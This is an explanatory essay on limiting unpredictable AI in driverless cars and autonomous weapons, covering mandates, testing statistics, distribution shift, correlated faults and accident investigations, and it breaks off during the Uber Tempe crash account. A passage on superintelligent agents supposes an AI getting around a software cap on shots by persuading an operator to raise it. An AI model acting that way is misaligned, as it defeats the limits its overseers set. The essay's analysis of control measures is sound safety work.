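# Unpredictable AI Where Mistakes Can Kill, and How to Limit What It May Do

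## What makes an AI system unpredictable, and what a mandate is

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is unpredictable to the degree that the people responsible for it cannot say in advance what it will do or what effects will follow. This is a nuisance in a film recommender, but in cars, hospitals and weapons a single wrong action can kill. Engineers and governments therefore try to make these systems err less and to limit what they may do in case they still err. Those limits define a system's mandate, which is everything it may do without asking a person. A mandate covers the task, the objects or targets the system may act on, where and when it may act, how many actions it may take, how large those actions may be, and the conditions under which it must stop.

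### A taxi and a munition

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In August 2026 it opened its Dallas service to anyone with its app, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Once a passenger is on board, the car chooses its lane, its speed and when to turn across oncoming traffic, without a person approving each move. But Waymo limits where the car may go. That August, the company did not yet offer freeway routes to Dallas riders. It was about to begin driverless tests on the freeways, the last step before opening them to the public.

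A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 models, which at least 16 states have acquired. One of the most studied is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries built to attack air-defence radars. The crew that launches a Harpy knows that there are radars in an area but not exactly where, because radars move. The weapon flies there, searches for radar signals and can dive on their source without further human action. The related Harop has the same shape but carries a camera and a two-way data link, and an operator guides the attack (The Aviationist, *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions*, 2022).

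The Harpy therefore fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system: a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* points out that the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both use a version of this definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* spells out the consequence that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

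Sources disagree on whether loitering munitions as a class meet that definition. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, cited in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, defines them as fully autonomous. Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertise most current models as needing an operator to authorise each strike. Some of those models nonetheless appear to have a latent ability to attack on sensor data alone, according to the ICRC's *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), and it is unclear whether any army has used even the Harpy in its autonomous mode. The same airframe can evidently be given quite different mandates.

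*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) similarly defines autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals. Autonomy comes in degrees and differs from intelligence, which is the ability to work out the best course of action. People decide how much autonomy to give a system, so it does not gain more simply by becoming more intelligent.

### Errors, environments and effects

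In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) asked what it means for a military AI system to be predictable, a question already central to the debate about autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts adopt the study's definition of predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a system's outputs or effects. Under this definition, surprises can come from the system's own errors, the environment it operates in, or the effects of its actions.

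The technical side of unpredictability is that a system may make more errors in use than it did in testing. A car's software might mistake a drifting plastic bag for a child and brake hard, or a munition's software might mistake a tractor for a tank.

The environment can make a system unpredictable even when every part works as intended, because nobody can list in advance everything the system will meet. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several of its taxis entered sections closed for construction, and that it had begun to return by late July. The closures had changed the road, but one could fairly call this an error of the cars as well, and in practice the two sources mix. The problem is worse in war, because an enemy changes the environment on purpose. Bode and Watts list decoys, along with weather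 and background clutter, among the things that degrade automatic target recognition.

Effects are what happens after the action. They can be harmful even when the machine correctly judges what is in front of it. A munition may hit the right radar, but the blast kills a family in the house behind it, or a driverless taxi may rightly stop for an obstacle but block a fire engine. Spazian and colleagues also warn that hidden interactions between systems, for example within a swarm, can create feedback loops nobody planned.

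Distinguishing the sources of unpredictability matters because they call for different remedies. Better training may reduce how often the system mistakes a tractor for a tank, but it doesn't protect the house behind the radar. A smaller warhead or a rule against striking near houses would help protect it.

### Reliable and still unpredictable

Reliability measures how often a system fails, while predictability concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. The distinction comes from the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Software that correctly identifies 999 of every 1,000 vehicles has a good reliability figure, but nobody can tell from that figure whether it will misidentify the vehicle now in view. If the software controls a weapon, that mistake could kill people nearby.

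A system can also be unreliable but predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates reliability from predictability on the ground that failure can itself be predictable. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance on automotive safety from the University of York, Hawkins gives the example of car cameras that may work poorly when bright sun strikes them at a low angle. Such a car is unreliable at sunset, but its engineers know this, so they can write the lighting conditions into its limits and keep it off the road at that hour.

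A mandate can thus deal more easily with a known weakness than an unknown one, since someone can name the condition and forbid it. If anything helps against an unknown weakness, it is a limit that works whatever the failure turns out to be, such as a boundary on the map or a cap on the number of shots.

The ICRC paper also distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense (knowing the process by which a system works) from predictability in a broad sense (knowing the outcome). A landmine is predictable in the narrow sense because its mechanism is simple and easy to understand completely, but the soldier who buries it cannot know who will step on it. The ICRC argues that all autonomous systems are somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense because their surroundings trigger them. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense too.

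### Programmed and learned systems

In a programmed system, people write the rules, such as one that makes a car brake whenever an obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance. An engineer can read the rule and work out what it does with a given input, although long programs still surprise their authors.

Developers don't write the rules that a learned system uses to make decisions. They collect examples, such as many thousands of pictures labeled "tank" or "no tank", and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The resulting system may work very well, even though no line of its code describes what a tank looks like.

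Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, uses this case in a podcast by Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), *Predictability & understanding technology*. Users of a learned tank recogniser know that it will attack things that look like tanks, but they don't know which features set it off, so they cannot say what else might. Moyes asks that users be able to explain, before they launch a weapon, the external conditions that will make it apply force. He does not ask soldiers to read code, just as people on a video call don't need to understand the software. Where the training method makes such an explanation impossible, Moyes thinks that method may be an unacceptable basis for choosing targets.

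One could object that this asks too much. People trust many things because they have worked well in the past, even though they can't explain how they work, and a recogniser that engineers have tested on enough tanks, tractors and buses might deserve the same trust. I think this objection has some force, but it depends on the tests resembling the conditions in which the recogniser is used.

A system that goes on learning in use is harder to predict. Holland Michel, quoted by Bode and Watts, warns that it may acquire behaviours that nobody has tested, and Moyes would rule out any weapon that can change its own targets after launch. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports that large language models, which learn from text and produce text, are hard to predict even when they function as designed, though thorough evaluation can reduce the difficulty.

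### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a system and those it meets in use. It can make a system much less accurate in use than in testing. In an invented example, a recogniser errs on 1% of images in clear weather and 20% in fog. Its overall error rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by each condition's share of the images. If one test image in a hundred shows fog, the recogniser errs on about 1.2% of the test images. On a coast where half the images show fog, the same software errs on 10.5%.

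The fog example is a mild case because someone had measured the error rate in fog. For a condition that never came up in testing, there is no error rate to use in the calculation. Spazian and colleagues count mismatches between development data and deployment data among the most common data problems in autonomous systems. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, describes the resulting failures as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", meaning that some are certain to happen but no one can say which.

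### The parts of a mandate

If nobody can foresee every failure, it makes sense to restrict the situations in which failures can happen and the harm they can do. Bode and Watts, again drawing on Holland Michel, write that unpredictability rises when the task or environment is more complex, or when more systems interact. The ICRC argues in its 2019 paper that limits on task, environment, duration and area can make the consequences of using a system more predictable.

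Car engineers and weapons lawyers have drawn up fairly similar lists of limits. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather, places and times, in which an automated vehicle's makers intend it to drive. For weapons, the ICRC (2022) proposes limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope, scale and situations of use, and requirements for human supervision. The table lists the parts of a mandate for an automated vehicle and for the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

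| Part of the mandate | Driverless taxi | Loitering munition (Harpy) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry passengers to their destination | Find and destroy air-defence radars |
| Objects or targets | Passengers to carry; people, vehicles and obstacles to avoid | Any signal source that matches the target profile |
| Place | The service area and the permitted roads within it | The area that the crew programs before launch |
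| Time | The hours and weather that the ODD allows | Until it strikes or runs out of fuel |
| Number and size of actions | No fixed number of trips or manoeuvres | One strike with one warhead |
| Stopping conditions | Conditions outside the ODD, or a fault that makes driving unsafe | A strike or the end of its fuel |
| Who may change it | The company, with official approval where the law requires it | The crew before launch, nobody afterwards |

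A target profile is the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. Bode and Watts stress that a profile can only approximate what the user means to hit. A radar signal is a fairly good sign of a radar, but it doesn't show who is standing next to the antenna.

The entries also differ in what it takes to enforce them, and a limit seems to give weaker protection if it relies on the system's own perception, which may be failing. The Harpy's limit of one warhead holds whatever errors its software makes, but its target profile protects bystanders only as well as the sensor and software can tell a radar from something else. The taxi's weather limit has the same problem. Hawkins notes that a vehicle must detect when its permitted conditions no longer hold and then either hand control to a driver or reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state. A taxi with nobody at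 the wheel can only stop, and it will not stop for fog it fails to detect.

The last row is easy to overlook and changes quickly. San Diego got driverless taxis after Waymo received a final approval in August 2026 (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*). In October, the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

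Something similar is happening with weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports that such systems can operate for longer, over larger areas, against more types of target and in greater numbers. Militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, but the ICRC (2026) sees those constraints loosening. Every such extension is a deliberate distribution shift, so a good record under the old mandate is only partial evidence of how a system will perform under the new one.

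### People in the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it, while a human on the loop watches the system act and can stop it. The Harop's operator is in the loop, so the munition's mandate covers the flight to the area but not the strike.

Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Manufacturers say "in the loop" when an operator authorises a strike on a target the system has picked. Bode and Watts, in a scheme based on work by Noel Sharkey, call the same arrangement "on the loop". For a particular weapon, it is safer to ask what happens if the operator does nothing. If the attack goes ahead, the operator is on the loop at best.

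According to the ICRC's 2019 paper, a person supervising from on the loop needs awareness of the situation, enough time to step in, and a working means of doing so, such as a radio link. An operator who has a stop button but only half a second to press it has little control. The ICRC calls such supervision a minimum requirement for autonomous weapons but "not a panacea", partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

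Evidence about which limits work comes from statistical theory, accident investigations, fleet records, hospital studies, reports from wars, experiments on models and on their human supervisors, tests of technical safeguards, and the legal texts on weapons. Each kind has to be weighed separately. An accident investigation, for example, can explain one death without showing how often such deaths happen. Fleet records can provide a rate, but it applies only to the streets where the fleet drove.

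## Why testing cannot rule out rare fatal errors

Testers can measure how often a system makes common errors by running it for a long time and counting them. This works badly for an error that kills once in a hundred million miles, because testers would need to drive more miles than they can before release. Their results would also apply only to the software and conditions they tested.

### How much a clean record proves

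Suppose a car has the same small probability F of causing a death in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. It gets through a single mile without a death with probability 1 − F, and through n miles with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. A tester wants to show that F lies below some limit, and the car completes n miles without a death. A car exactly at the limit could have done the same by luck, with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. The tester may claim confidence C once that probability has dropped to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

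n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

where ln is the natural logarithm and the approximation is very close for small F. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The tester therefore needs about three times as many clean miles as a car at the limit would drive, on average, between deaths.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied this formula to American roads. Crashes there killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate (F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile), a driverless car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers were that year. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

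Here, "95% confidence" means only that a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, not that the car has a 95% chance of being safe. The test is also very hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average in 275 million miles, so it would pass only one time in twenty. A car twice as safe would still fail almost four times in five. If one death does occur, the car would need a total of about 435 million miles to reach the same confidence.

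Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles of driving. A car that really was 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so measuring them takes less driving. For example, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury are enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher than the human rate. Companies can therefore learn a good deal about minor crashes before release, but they learn about deaths mostly afterwards, from fleets that already carry the public.

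These figures also assume that failures are independent of one another. A fault that appears on one wet evening may well appear again a mile later. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption of independence and finds that the more failures come in runs, the more driving an assessor needs for the same confidence.

### Rates far below one in a hundred million

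Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. They often require a life-critical system's probability of failure to be around 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, over a flight of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the formula gives about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered the stricter case of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

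When engineers repair faults as they find them, they fix the frequent ones early, and the faults that remain are rare and slow to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to check whether repairs improve reliability faster than the arithmetic above suggests. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

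A more recent approach uses test results to forecast risk at the scale of actual use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, then uses the pattern among the riskiest queries to estimate how the risk grows over a much larger number of queries. This avoids running billions of tests. But it assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, so distribution shift can make the forecast unreliable, just as it does with an ordinary test.

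Testing may still be enough for some kinds of software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli themselves found an exception for systems that receive few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second needs over a million years of testing, while one with a single input per month needs 16 days. They thought this exception was of little help for flight controls, which have to respond many times a second. But any system that makes few dangerous decisions needs less testing, since each decision can carry a larger share of the permitted risk.

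Engineers can also examine the program itself. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines random sampling with an analysis of the paths a program can take. This helps most when failures are rare but clustered in regions of the input space that sampling alone would seldom reach. It probably suits hand-written safety software better than a large neural network, which has no comparable set of readable rules.

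Another option is to use evidence from outside the road test. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) asked how many clean miles an assessor needs if they already have some grounds for trust. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles to conclude that they are at least as safe as human drivers. One who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million, considerably more than in the RAND calculation. The result therefore depends mostly on the prior confidence, which needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means.

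The records also need enough detail. A monitor that decides whether to override a car's driving software can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real one, and a log may record the failure but not its type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

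### What an update does to the record

All these calculations assume the system doesn't change, but companies update driving software often. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a claim about reliability only for the version of the software that was tested. Zhao and colleagues point out that if a car kills someone during testing, the company has to redesign it, and the redesign may make the data on deaths obsolete.

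Suppose the owner of the 100-car fleet above replaces its software every three months and counts only the miles driven by the current version. The fleet drives about 5.5 million miles in that time. If no one dies, those miles show at 95% confidence only that the cars cause no more than 55 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit 50 times the human rate.

Discarding all the miles driven before an update would be too strict. Salako and Muhammad summarise methods for reusing that evidence, provided the assessor can justify believing that the update was an improvement. That belief seems reasonable when an engineer has corrected ten lines of code and can trace what they affect. It is much harder to justify when a company has retrained a neural network, because training may change any of the network's internal numbers.

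### Equal scores, different behaviour

A new version of a system can score as well as the old one on the company's standard tests and still behave differently in use, so matching the old score is not enough to justify releasing it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. The test scores do not distinguish these models, so which one the company gets depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers with which training starts.

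D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image recogniser 50 times, changing only those random starting numbers. On the standard test, the 50 models scored almost the same, identifying 75.9% of images correctly on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On coarse, blocky versions of the images, average accuracy dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test gave little indication of how well it would do on the damaged images.

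They found something similar in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions, again differing only in random starting numbers, performed about equally well on the standard test, but their results varied more on pictures from a type of camera not used in training. They also compared how closely two of the versions' confidence scores matched their accuracy. The two versions were almost identical in this respect on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

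Underspecification differs from ordinary distribution shift because the loss in performance under new conditions depends on which version of the model a hospital happens to have. If every version got worse by the same amount, the hospital could measure the loss once and allow for it. But a retrained version may not share the strengths of the one before it.

The experiments were done in 2020 on models that are now old, so we can learn little about current systems from their exact figures. But researchers are still studying the problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between training runs to the statistics for comparing medical imaging models. In its simulations, developers then need more evidence to claim that one model outperforms another.

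The best remedy D'Amour and colleagues offer is to test directly for the behaviour that matters, for example by trying the new camera before a clinic buys it. That is sensible, but it only covers cases that somebody thought to test. A limit on use can also cover the cases nobody thought of. A clinic could allow the system to read pictures only from the four camera types that its developers tested, which would exclude any other type.

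### The small share outside the tested domain

Even in familiar conditions, a test result depends on how common each condition is in the test, as with the recogniser on the foggy coast. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a program that scores 94% when most of the test pictures show cats, 86% when most show dogs, and 90.7% when the pictures match the mixture of cats and dogs in Germany.

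For a system with a restricted mandate, the most important mixture is between operation inside the tested domain and operation outside it. Let e be the share of miles outside, r_in the rate of fatal errors per mile inside, and r_out the rate outside. The overall rate is then

r = (1 − e) · r_in + e · r_out

In an invented example, a car has r_in = 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, close to the rate for human drivers, and is a thousand times more dangerous outside its domain, so r_out = 10⁻⁵. If it drives 0.1% of its miles outside the domain, those miles add 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ to its overall death rate, about as much as all its other miles combined. This roughly doubles the total, to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

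| Share of miles outside the domain (e) | Risk from miles inside | Risk from miles outside | Total per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 × 10⁻⁸ | 11 × 10⁻⁸ |

In the middle row, even a car that never made a fatal error inside its domain would have a total risk of 10⁻⁸. Its makers could reduce the risk more by keeping the car inside its domain than by improving how it drives there. They could also try to reduce r_out, but they would struggle to measure it. To show at 95% confidence that r_out is no higher than 10⁻⁵, they would need about 300,000 miles outside the domain without a fatal error. A fleet that does only 0.1% of its driving outside the domain would need to drive about 300 million miles in total to reach that number.

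The formula oversimplifies conditions outside the domain. There is no single r_out, since a flooded road and a police cordon are dangerous in different ways, and most of the values are unknown. In war, an enemy will also try to increase both e and r_out. Still, the formula shows why a boundary helps. If the boundary holds, e stays close to zero, so the unknown r_out matters little. How well the boundary holds depends partly on monitors that detect when the car leaves its domain.

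A company can also let an AI do more as evidence of its safety accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company releases vehicles in stages. Safe driving at one stage supports a claim about a limited stretch of future driving, and further safe driving gradually strengthens that claim. The method exposes fewer people to the cars while the evidence is limited. It doesn't establish how the cars will perform in a new city, because that is a new domain with its own error rate.

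### Four hundred attacks and one shared fault

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an army carries out 400 engagements with autonomous weapons, each with a 1% chance of hitting something it shouldn't. The expected number of wrong attacks is 400 × 0.01 = 4, whether each weapon errs independently or there is a 1% chance that one common fault makes every weapon err. With independent errors, the total will probably be close to 4, but with a common fault there is a 99% chance of no wrong attacks and a 1% chance of 400.

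| 400 engagements, 1% error rate | Independent errors | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of no wrong attack | 1.8% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 10 wrong attacks | about 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 400 are wrong | practically zero | 1% |

An army whose weapons shared the fault would probably notice no problem for a long time. In 99 campaigns out of 100 its weapons would perform perfectly, and in the other they would make 400 wrong attacks. Real systems fall between this extreme and fully independent errors, but even a small correlation makes the number of wrong attacks vary much more. If ρ is the correlation between any two errors, the variance of that number is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of engagements and p the error rate. With n = 400 and p = 0.01, the standard deviation is 2 when ρ is zero and about 9 when ρ is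 0.05.

Weapons that run the same software share its faults. Scharre (2016) makes this a central argument for caution in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He defines damage potential as the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the number and size of its warheads, how fast it attacks, its range and how long a person needs to step in. Scharre adds that militaries must count the damage potential of every copy in operation at the time, because a flaw in one is probably present in all.

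The same software error would do different amounts of damage in different weapons. Scharre compares several that could use the same sensor and software to find radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has more chances to find a wrong target, though it can hit only one. An autonomous drone with several missiles, which he describes as a hypothetical design, could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

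Scharre recounts a shared fault in eight F-22 fighters, which lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testers had not caught how the software would react to the crossing. Having separate teams write their own versions of a program helps only partly, because the versions can still share faults. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

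Scharre thinks differences between people protect them against mass failure, since thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is mostly persuasive, but the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment were people too, and their mistakes overlapped. Soldiers who act on the same faulty intelligence, or follow advice from the same software, may also make the same mistake.

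A cap on actions is most useful against shared faults. Suppose the army must stop after every 20 engagements while a person checks the results. If errors are independent, this changes little, and 400 engagements still produce about four wrong attacks. If the weapons share a fault, the person finds that the first 20 attacks were all wrong and calls off the rest. The worst case falls from 400 wrong attacks to 20, and the average falls from 4 to 0.2. This works only if the person can find out what the weapons hit, which may take days in a war. The cap must also cover the whole force, because an army could launch 400 Harpies even though each carries only one warhead.

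*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents. It examines what a developer may conclude when an agent has failed every test of its ability to complete a dangerous task. In its example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails ten tests at each. If every failure in actual use sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that limit for only 10 attempts. A safety claim therefore has to state how many attempts the agent may make and what it may carry over between them.

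Their result also doesn't hold when the steps share a hidden cause. Suppose each of two steps succeeds 1% of the time. If the successes are independent, an agent that tries each step once has a 0.01% chance of completing both. If a hidden condition makes both steps succeed or fail together, the chance is 1%, a hundred times higher, although testing each step separately would give the same results.

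### Agents smarter than the people who limit them

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of such a system, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its every decision.

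Taxis and loitering munitions are not smarter than people in this general sense, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. Even for a system that is smarter, the proof rules out only perfect prediction of every decision. A weak chess player can often predict that a strong program will recapture a queen, even without being able to play as well. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He notes that the makers of Deep Blue, a chess computer, could not predict its moves but could predict that it would try to win.

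He also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. The theorem is important, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially a short one. For example, an engineer may well be able to prove that a simple counter blocks the 21st shot, even if nobody can predict where the first 20 will go.

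The main reply is that people can limit a system's effects without predicting each of its actions. Yampolskiy himself quotes versions of this reply. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent from its design, and Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some outcomes. The Harpy's fuel and single warhead are modest limits of this kind, even though its crew cannot predict which radar it will attack.

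However, this reply works only if the bound holds. Yampolskiy draws on the idea that a sufficiently capable agent might use facts unknown to its makers to find strategies they would not have recognised in advance. Such an agent might get around a software limit of 20 shots, perhaps by persuading an operator to raise it, but it would have a harder time firing a 21st missile from a launcher that holds 20. Even a physical cap limits only the direct damage, not the other side's response, and Scharre warns that one unintended attack during a crisis could lead to escalation.

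## What accident investigations found

Accident investigators start from a single crash and work backwards. They read the flight recorder or the car's logs, interview the people involved, and try to determine which of the things that went wrong mattered. Logs are especially useful for an automated system because they often show how the software classified each object, second by second. In each of the cases below, which come from air defence, driverless cars and airliners, the system did something its designers or users had permitted.

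### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a ground radar with missile launchers. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

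During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot's task was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, it had no assigned role against aircraft. Yet between 23 March and 2 April, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

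The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the battery's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply with a code, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

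The Patriot's computer recognised missiles by their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was likely to use.

An encrypted IFF reply would still have prevented the attack, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery had not loaded the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft also used. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.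 It also found that a short delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

According to Hawley, commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for its target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and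 killed the pilot.

The US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that version, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each station's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered two missiles launched. The accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. In either case, the extra stations gave little protection because their errors were not independent.

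The Defense Science Board also found that the Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would report about nine false missiles, half of all the missiles it reported. In an attack by 900 real missiles, the same nine errors would make up 1% of the reports. At that error rate, the Army's training, which taught operators to trust the software, would be sensible in the larger attack but dangerous in this war.

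After the second shootdown, the US Air Force forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This limit did not depend on the radar or the IFF equipment being right, and the Patriots fired no more missiles in that war. But the limit removed most of the Patriots' protection against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley says it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

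A similar mistake occurred in December 2024, when the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and nearly hit another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

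Uber had set fairly narrow limits on where and when the car could drive itself. The software could take control only on routes Uber had mapped, and it kept checking its position against the map. Uber allowed speeds up to 45 miles per hour and driving in the dark, but excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. The car broke none of these limits, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber's operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk and were trained for it, but the software had no provision for them.

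| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
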